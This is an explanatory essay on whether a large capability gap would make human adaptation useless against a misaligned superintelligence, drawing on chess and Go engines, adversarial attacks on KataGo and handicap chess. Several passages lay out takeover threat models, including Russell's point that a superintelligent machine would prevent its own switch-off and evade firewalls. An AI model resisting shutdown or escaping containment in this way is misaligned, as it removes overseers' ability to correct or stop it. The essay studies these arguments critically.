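# Can a Large Enough Capability Gap Make Adaptation Useless? Gorillas, Chess Engines and the AI-Risk Argument

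## The argument that a large enough gap defeats adaptation

The capability-gap argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that humans could not defend themselves against a sufficiently superior AI by learning from its behaviour and responding to it. A capability gap is a difference in ability between two sides in a contest. Adaptation is a change one side makes to its behaviour, equipment or biology in response to what the other does. In most contests both sides adapt, which keeps either from gaining a decisive advantage. Proponents of the argument think this holds only while the gap is modest, and that beyond some size the weaker side can keep adapting and still lose. Their standard examples are gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions, and chess players facing computer programs (engines) far stronger than any human. They have in mind a superintelligence,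 a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and they suppose it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse.

A trick ordinarily works less well the second time. If a footballer takes every penalty low and to the left, goalkeepers who have watched him will start diving that way. A new weapon likewise does its greatest damage before the enemy has copied it or learned to take cover. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts how the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort concluded from this that a rational player in a game may have to act at random to avoid being second-guessed, which makes sense only against an opponent who watches and learns.

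A large enough capability gap could make adaptation useless by leaving the stronger side with an answer to every defence. When the weaker side loses to an attack and works out a defence, that defence helps a great deal if the stronger side has no other attack or needs a long time to find one. It helps little if the stronger side has a dozen more attacks ready, and not at all if the stronger side foresaw the defence and planned around it. The weaker side improves in all of these cases, but the improvement may not be enough to win. For example, a chess player who studies each of his losses to an engine becomes a better player but still loses the next game.

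### Gorillas and the "second species"

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared humanity's prospects with those of the apes since at least 2016. In a Scientific American article that year, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered primates would probably wish they had not. He also likened a conflict with superintelligent machines to a chess match with the real world as the board. He attributed the danger to machines becoming very good at achieving something other than what people really want, and dismissed the Hollywood idea of machines spontaneously turning evil.

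Russell named the comparison the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, he notes that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

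The image rests on an argument that Russell credits to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control. As Russell retold it in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, human power over the world comes from intelligence, so more intelligent systems will be more powerful, and humans would then have to keep power over them forever. In his 2022 essay, Russell defined power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Those actions include adaptation, so by definition an opponent's adaptation cannot stop a side with enough power from achieving its objectives. It remains to be shown that greater intelligence brings power in so strong a sense. Russell does not treat the loss of control as inevitable, and he uses the problem to argue for building machines that are uncertain about what humans want and defer to them.

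Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related argument in *AGI safety from first principles*, which he calls the "second species" argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Ngo argues that AIs will eventually surpass humans at the tasks that maintain this control. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

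Ngo breaks this down into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this if people make no concerted effort to prevent it. His claims about goals explain why there would be a conflict, while the capability gap bears on who would win it. Ngo offers a mechanism for winning, in which AIs turn thinking into control through coordination and technology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He likes it as an intuition pump but says it is very far from airtight.

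### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who hear that an AI would defeat humanity are likely to ask how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has a reply that goes back to his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. The essay asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster if you play too weakly to tell their moves apart. Yudkowsky's best guess at the next move would be the same for both players. His belief affects only his prediction of the result, where he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. His second example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. This requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get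 there and knows the city.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the point to chess engines in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish 17, a leading engine, to predict its moves, they write, but anybody can predict the winner. They argue that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever it is steering toward. In a footnote they explain how both can be true in chess, where the rules are fully known. The rules settle the consequences of every position, but no mind can see them all. When a stronger player makes a move that surprises a weaker one, the weaker player learns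 something new about the position and should revise his expectations of the result.

People adapt to a threat by forming some idea of the attack and preparing a defence against it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the weaker side will not be able to form that idea, so its failure to imagine how an AI would win is not evidence that the AI would lose.

It is also not evidence that the AI would win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that the same pattern holds for any control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. But if the windows are left open in January, the room may never reach 20°C because the heater is too weak. A forecast of the outcome therefore needs some reason to think that the system can overcome whatever pushes the other way. The commenter based the forecast about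 Kasparov on his track record, and for Stockfish the reason is a long record of games. No superintelligence exists, so there is no such record, and the case has to rest on general premises.

### The five premises

Put together, these authors' statements need five premises to reach the conclusion that adaptation would be useless.

1. The gap will be large. AIs will far exceed humans at the kinds of thinking that decide the contest. Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine remembers very well and cannot plan, while a chess program does the reverse. He still expects that AI systems general enough to cover every kind of thinking would already be far ahead of humans in many of them, thanks to speed, memory and input bandwidth. Ngo, interviewed in Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, compares intelligence with size: height and weight are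 different things, and a machine can still be bigger than a person. Nor does the stronger side have to lead everywhere. The blogger titotal argues in *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* that the engine does not understand chess better than all humans in all situations, and that it beats them anyway.

2. Ability at thinking turns into control of the contest. Not every mental ability does. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that they survive only because humans allow it. The premise needs abilities of the sort Ngo lists, ones that produce technology and coordination.

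3. The weaker side cannot learn fast enough. Ngo asks Filan's listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, sped up 1,000 times, after the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years. At that speed 500 years of thinking takes six months. Against this he sets the pace at which societies respond to threats: decades for global warming, and months or years even for the coronavirus. He grants that the scientists would find it harder to engage with the outside world. That concession matters, because a thousandfold speed-up in thought does not make an experiment or a building project finish a thousand times sooner.

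4. The weaker side's numbers, tools and resources do not make up the difference. Humans start with billions of people and every factory and army. On his blog Cold Takes, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber humans and command more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated. Ngo adds a reason to expect large numbers: copying a trained model is very cheap.

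5. The weaker side cannot leave the contest or change its rules. The obvious way out is to switch the machine off. Russell answers that humans can no more do this than they can beat AlphaGo, a champion program for the board game Go, "just by putting stones on the right squares". A machine fails at almost any objective if someone switches it off, so a superintelligent one will have thought of the possibility and taken steps to prevent it. He is no more hopeful about sealing the machine behind a firewall, since nobody has yet built one that is secure even against ordinary humans.

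If one premise holds by a wide margin, that might make up for another falling short. For example, if Karnofsky is right about the number of AIs, a much smaller gap in ability would be enough. The argument is weakest where a premise has to hold without such help, as in Russell's reply about the off switch, which works only if the machine is already so far ahead that it has anticipated every attempt to stop it.

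### Closed and open contests

How much an example can support these premises depends on the kind of contest it comes from. A closed contest has fixed moves, fixed sides and a fixed way of winning. Chess is closed, so a losing player cannot bring in a queen from another board or change the rules to make stalemate a win. In an open contest, either side can invent moves, bring in allies, change the stakes or refuse to take part. Wars and elections are largely open, and a conflict between humans and a misaligned AI would be too. Openness does not automatically favour the weaker side, because the stronger side can also invent moves. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter "We'd Lose", covers technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. It describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as a "dicey affair",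 which is milder than the chapter's title.

The two standard analogies support different premises. Chess is good evidence that a very large gap can exist and that study and practice may fail to close it. It doesn't show whether ability at thinking brings control outside the game, or whether numbers or an exit would help, because the rules give both sides the same pieces and treat walking away as a loss. The gorilla case comes from a contest without fixed rules, and it supports the claim that ability at thinking brings control, since the physically weaker species ended up in charge. How much of that came from individual intelligence is a separate question. The case doesn't measure the gap between humans and a future AI, and it is poor evidence that tools and numbers cannot save the weaker side, since gorillas had no significant amount of either. Transpolitica lists technology, strength of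 numbers and cunning as the means by which humans hold stronger animals in check, and humans would bring all of them to a contest with machines. Someone who moves between the analogies can end up combining the certainty of defeat in chess with the stakes of the gorilla case, although neither example has both.

Chess has one more advantage as evidence, which is that players can measure the gap. They do it with Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength whose difference predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and the expected score is the average number of points per game. For a player whose rating is D points lower than the opponent's, the formula is

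expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. With a difference of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. That is about nine points in a hundred games, perhaps many of them from draws. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. titotal puts Stockfish more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, so that human's expected score against it is about 1%.

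The formula never gives an expected score of zero, so in chess "useless" is a matter of degree. An expected score of 1% is worth more to a player with a thousand games ahead than to one who has a single game with everything staked on it, and people who worry about AI think humanity is closer to the second position. Open contests have no comparable number because there is no long series of games between fixed opponents from which to calculate one.

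Sceptics complain that people who reason from these analogies assume most of what they need to prove. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book counts whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled. People chose Stockfish and *Homo sapiens* as examples after the gap had opened, so these cases cannot show that AI will open one as wide, or that every field leaves as much room above human performance as chess does. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws from chess AI the lesson that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Its author suspects that humans would have at least considered any energy technology a superintelligence built, because the physics is so constrained and well understood. Chess is also a closed contest, in which the losing side may not change the game. And the gorillas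 faced humans bare-handed, whereas an AI would face people with weapons, written records and control of the electricity supply.

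## Chess and Go engines against human players

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points for the machine. Six games are too few to measure a lead that small, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of his losses had been a win. His rating at the time was 2795, according to the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, only 87 points more. The best engines are now rated above 3600, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700.

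Carlsen at his peak would therefore have faced today's Stockfish with a deficit of 818 points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(818/400)) = 1 / (1 + 111) ≈ 0.9%

The human would score about nine points in a thousand games. Draws are so common in top-level chess that, according to the post, nearly all of those points would probably come from them, so a realistic result would be 18 draws and 982 losses.

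The figure is reliable only if the two ratings share a scale. Grandmasters' ratings come from games against other humans, while engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would leave the predictions for games between engines unchanged but would change the prediction for Carlsen against an engine. Only games between humans and engines can link the two scales, and serious games of that kind are now rare.

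Go programs are also hard to rate against humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength, in human terms, of a copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing itself. The copy had never played a rated human, so they chained together results involving other programs and players of known strength. One chain gave a rating of 3174, roughly 300th in the world, and another gave 3813, just short of the top human's 3845.

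An error of 200 points in the chess figure would put the human's expected score between 0.3% and 2.8%, so the human would still lose nearly every game. More directly, in 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, after starting two pawns down.

### Why adaptation stopped paying

Human players once had an answer to chess engines. Early programs searched only a limited number of moves ahead, so they could not detect consequences beyond that point. Humans exploited this with "anti-computer" play. They locked the pawns to keep the position closed, which avoided the tactical exchanges that engines calculate best, and slowly prepared an attack behind the pawns. A plan that needed twenty quiet moves could be winning before the engine detected a threat.

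Engines overcame this weakness mostly by searching further ahead. Faster hardware and better ways of discarding bad moves let them search deep enough to cover most human plans. Developers also improved how engines judge positions that they cannot calculate to the end, and some engines, such as Leela Chess Zero, learn to judge them by playing millions of games against themselves. The human still had to keep the position closed for the whole game without one serious mistake, against an opponent that checked for a breakthrough on every move.

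In April 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang played 44 games against an early version of Leela running on a single consumer graphics card, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*. He lost all six games in which each side had five or fifteen minutes. He drew three of the eight one-minute games, each time by building a fortress, a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break through. These games ended under the fifty-move rule, which makes a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. His only win came with 15 seconds per side, when Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the mistake. Tang scored 4 points in the 44 games, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 400 points lower, but he scored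 all of them in games where the engine had a minute or less.

Humans have also had decades to study with engines, and they have improved. Stafford reports work by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020), who counted how often players in 125 years of professional tournament games chose the move that Stockfish ranks first. The share has risen steadily, and faster among players born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong engines became available at home. Part of this could be imitation, since the measure counts agreement with Stockfish. The engines improved by far more over the same period.

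Studying engines has not closed the gap because they have few habits that players can learn and counter. An engine's main advantage is that it calculates more accurately than a human in almost any position. A player can memorise its moves in an opening, but once the game leaves those lines the player has to calculate alone, and the engine's advantage is as large as ever. The engine also doesn't need to respond to what humans learn. Stockfish's developers test each change in games between versions of the engine, so it keeps improving even if no human plays it.

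Something similar happened in Go after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. It used KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, to estimate how far the fate of each group of stones depended on the rest of the board, and combined these links into one number, called strategic tension. Tension is high when several fights are unresolved at once and a single move can affect all of them. In professional games it was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo. It then settled at a high level, a little below that of the engine Leela Zero. AlphaGo cannot have started a rise that began eight years earlier, although weaker programs already existed by then.

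Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as strong engines do. But in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while those of the tournament engines in the study seem to stay low. The comparison has limits, as Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that the professionals adopted the engines' style of play without matching their accuracy.

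### A gap that is uneven across skills

Engines are still worse than humans at judging some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. Black can move his king back and forth for the rest of the game, and even a beginner can see that it is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White and corrects this only when the fifty-move draw comes within its search. Leela, which relies more on learned judgement, does no better. The author and a friend also met the problem in an ordinary puzzle, where they were sure a line ten moves deep led to a fortress. The engine's rating matched their judgement only when they played through the moves.

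According to a commenter on the post, nobody has fixed this because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it performs well enough in games between versions of the engine, and code for detecting fortresses has historically added too little strength to justify the extra complexity. The post's author agreed that a fix for fortresses was probably possible, but thought the deeper flaw was that engines evaluate a position piecemeal, while humans see it as a whole.

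Stockfish wins almost every game despite its blind spot for fortresses. A blind spot helps the weaker side only if that side can reach it often enough and gain enough from it. Fortresses are rare, a player has to survive long enough to build one, and the reward is only half a point. The post predicts that blind spots in AI will likewise be of little help to humans. It says that a system better than humans at everything except the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark would still be "pretty capable of taking over the world".

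This seems right about chess, but only because humans have no reliable way to steer a game into the engine's worst positions and win there. An engine whose advantage varied more from position to position could have just as large a rating lead and still be beatable this way, as Go engines were.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues built a program solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves, but this attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

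The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It lured KataGo into passing, which let the game end while the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, and it used a different method.

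The second attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. It then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. Humans can easily learn to anticipate this. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, and it found the right move in none of them.

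The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because each player has a single number, which implies that whoever beats the strongest player will do even better against the others. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at 512 visits more than 600 points above the top human, for an expected human score of about 2%. That rating gap may describe ordinary games fairly, but it is useless for predicting KataGo's results against the attacker.

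Exploitability, the relevant measure here, is how much a perfectly adapted opponent could win on average against a given strategy. KataGo's exploitability was very high even though its average strength was far above any human's. This surprised people partly because idealised forms of self-play have been proven to converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training fell well short of that ideal.

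One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a strong Go player who studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without computer assistance during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program, the strongest then available on the KGS Go server, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. He also beat the server's program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other top programs.

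### Attempts to patch the weakness

The stronger side can adapt too. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate then fell, and it won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

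Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing three defences. The first was the continued training on ring positions by KataGo's developers. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the vulnerability. They then trained attackers against each finished defence.

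| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no training on rings | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
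| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The "gift" attacker instead gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking a stone back.

KataGo learns to beat the attackers it trains against, then loses to the next one. After nine rounds it could beat all the earlier attackers, but the new attackers use rings of a slightly different shape or size, and KataGo's training on the old rings did not carry over to them. Humans find these differences subtle, and the new rings are about as easy to defend against as the old ones. The transformer program has the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect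 that self-play is the cause, since a program that only ever faces a copy of itself may never meet the positions that expose its mistake.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually solve the problem. So far, patching has been easy only against attacks that stay the same.

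### What the attackers needed

Wang and colleagues had advantages that a human playing a game of Go does not. They could query a copy of KataGo about any position, though they could not look inside its network, and the copy did not learn from its losses. Only computing time limited how many practice games they could lose, and the ring attacker used about 14% as much of it as KataGo's training. People, including professionals, had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had ever exploited the weakness. Pelrine needed only the game records, but a computer search had produced them.

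Some later attacks took less computing power. The "gift" attacker took 6% as much as its target, and the attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo took less than 5%. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an attacker, so the computing power needed to find such weaknesses may fall further.

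It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a conflict with a misaligned AI. Developers have copies of their own systems and can test them as often as their resources allow, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attack developed on an openly available program could be used on a closed one. But humanity could not practice by losing thousands of rounds to the real opponent. A superintelligence might also notice the trick and change its play, which KataGo could not do between games because its network was fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending programs in a similar way, by having them update while an attacker is still probing them.

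The case refutes the simple version of the capability-gap argument, that a wide enough gap in general strength makes adaptation useless. The argument also needs the premise that the stronger side has no weakness the other can find and exploit in time. This might well be true of a superintelligence, but nobody can infer it from a rating.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

In 2019, human players faced a stronger program with little more than live games to learn from. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. On April 13 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public from April 18 to 21 to find out how exploitable it was. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot.

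*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The percentage slightly overstates the program's strength because it counts 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, most of them probably already lost. Humans won about 1% of the games that both sides played to the end.

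Berner and colleagues give only these totals, and the claim that a few teams could win repeatedly rests on press reports. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of the 42 games and three others won three in a row. These numbers are slightly inconsistent, since they leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams, but other reports also mention the ten-game streak. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes it to consistent "split-pushing", in which players attack several places at once and avoid group fights. That would make sense against OpenAI Five, which relied heavily on large group battles, according to Berner and colleagues.

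Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew the opposite lesson. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, he said that the Dota community had teamed up to catalogue every weakness and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots have. The first human victory took 459 games and more than six hours. The two observations are compatible, because almost all teams failed to adapt while one apparently found a method that worked repeatedly, perhaps one that took more skill than most teams had. Four days is also a short time to look for a weakness, given that KataGo's weakness went undetected through about three years of public use. OpenAI retired the program from competition after the trial, so nobody found out whether other teams could have learned to win the same way.

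## Handicap chess: how much material or time makes up for skill

Stockfish's lead over human players applies to games in which both sides start with the same pieces. Chess players have long used odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts with less material or time, to make uneven games worth playing. Odds can also be used to measure a gap in skill, by removing the stronger player's pieces until the two sides score equally and counting the missing material. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) lists handicaps for people who want to play the engine Leela, from a single knight up to a queen and two rooks.

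An extra piece makes up for a larger rating gap when the weaker player is more skilled. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that a knight makes up for about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is around the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. It makes up for about 600 if the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. A player needs some skill to use a material advantage, because weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight hardly matters.

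### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how large a handicap he would need to beat Stockfish 14. He estimated his own strength at about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, by converting his online ratings, and he put Stockfish at 3549. The Elo formula then gives him an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games. He took pieces off Stockfish's side and played it at the strongest setting on the website Lichess.

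Chess players count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material at the start | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games (about 90%) |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 2 wins in 4 games (about 50%) |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games (about 2%) |
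| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

Four games are very few, so the 50% for two bishops is a rough guess. The overall pattern is clear, though.

Titotal won by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he starts with 30% more material than Stockfish. Exchanging all the bishops and knights raises that lead to 50% (27 points to 18) and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder than two-bishop odds, although a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so he was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could join in, he had usually lost most of his lead.

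titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that he can win if he has an extra queen. If people discover a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's militaries while it still depends on humans for electricity and servers. He thinks there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might help defeat a more intelligent one.

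He also says we can learn very little from the experiment about how large the imbalance would have to be. Thirty percent more people would not be enough, since human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secret information, new technology and betrayal, none of which exist in chess, would also favour the more intelligent side.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor opponent for this test. It looks for the move that works best against the best possible reply, and when it starts without a queen, every move loses against the best reply. One reader, commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that this often leads Stockfish to run away with its king in lost endgames to delay checkmate as long as possible. The human then wins more easily because the king is no longer there to defend.

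A made-up example shows a better approach. Suppose an engine in a lost position has two moves. After the first, the game lasts a long time, and a human opponent has a 5% chance of spoiling the win. After the second, the human has a 70% chance of finding the one difficult reply that wins quickly, and if he misses it, the engine wins. Against a perfect opponent the first move is better because the game lasts longer. Against this human the second is far better because it wins 30% of the time. Strong humans choose moves of the second kind when they give odds. According to another commenter, Hikaru Nakamura reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen in every game.

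Leela's developers made this kind of play possible with a setting called contempt, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). The engine normally estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for two equal players. With contempt, the user enters a difference in strength and the engine adjusts its estimates to match. Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that a contempt of 400 makes the engine calculate as if its opponent were 400 Elo points weaker. The developers later also trained networks specifically for positions with missing pieces.

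Leela's odds programs played worse when they searched further ahead. Kaufman (2025), who chooses their networks and settings, explains why in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess. A deep search rates every move as hopeless and picks the one that would last longest against an engine like Stockfish. Kaufman therefore limited the search to roughly what a strong human could see, which at queen odds meant only 800 nodes (positions in the search) per move.

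Joshi (2025) found a way around this in *Search-contempt*. Ordinary search spends more and more of its effort on the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi's version does this only for the first few visits to a position where the opponent is to move, then freezes the proportions. A tempting but bad reply therefore keeps its share of the search, and the engine continues to count on some chance that the opponent will choose it. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35% of its games with 800 nodes and only 25% with 20,000. Joshi's version won 58% with 800 nodes and 82% with 20,000. Against humans online, it added about 150 Elo points.

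Leela avoids exchanges and steers toward unfamiliar pawn structures, which directly counters titotal's method. Kaufman thinks this makes sense against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, points out a weakness in such play, comparing it to throwing paper every time against someone who always throws rock. An opponent who recognised the pattern and played well enough could punish it.

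In the LessWrong comments, the lead developer of the Go program KataGo described how it deals with part of this problem. In some of its training games against itself, one side may search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to prefer positions where mistakes are likely, and the weaker side learns to keep things simple. Because both sides use the same network, the weaker side soon learns to avoid any trick that works too well, so only general methods of exploiting an advantage survive.

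By March 2025 these changes had made Leela much stronger at queen odds. Kaufman, quoted by a LessWrong commenter, estimated that a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2550 to score equally against it in games with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200, so the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 0.04%, compared with the 90% he got against Stockfish. The formula is crude over such a large difference, but another commenter was right to call the post's main result "severely undermined".

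*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it. That estimate is also out of date, though it may be right about AlphaZero, which had no training for the handicap. Kaufman estimated that in fast games against Leela with the same handicap, a typical 2300 player should lose and a typical 2400 player should win. A 2500 grandmaster would still be the favourite, but with a lead of perhaps 150 points instead of 1,000.

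### Leela's matches against strong players

The grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 at knight odds on 30 March 2024, with six wins, two draws and two losses. Leela was using an ordinary network with contempt. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid weaknesses that can't be repaired, and watch the clock. After winning the first two games at 5+3, he shortened the time to give Leela better chances, and both his losses came after that.

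In December 2024 Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, played Leela, which used a network trained for the handicap. He won one game, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that at 3+2 Navara scored 75% in six games and Liang 20% in ten. By the Elo formula, Navara performed about 190 points above Leela and Liang about 240 points below it, a difference of about 430 points. Sixteen games are too few to measure that difference precisely, but they suggest that whatever Navara had learned about the engine was out of date within a year.

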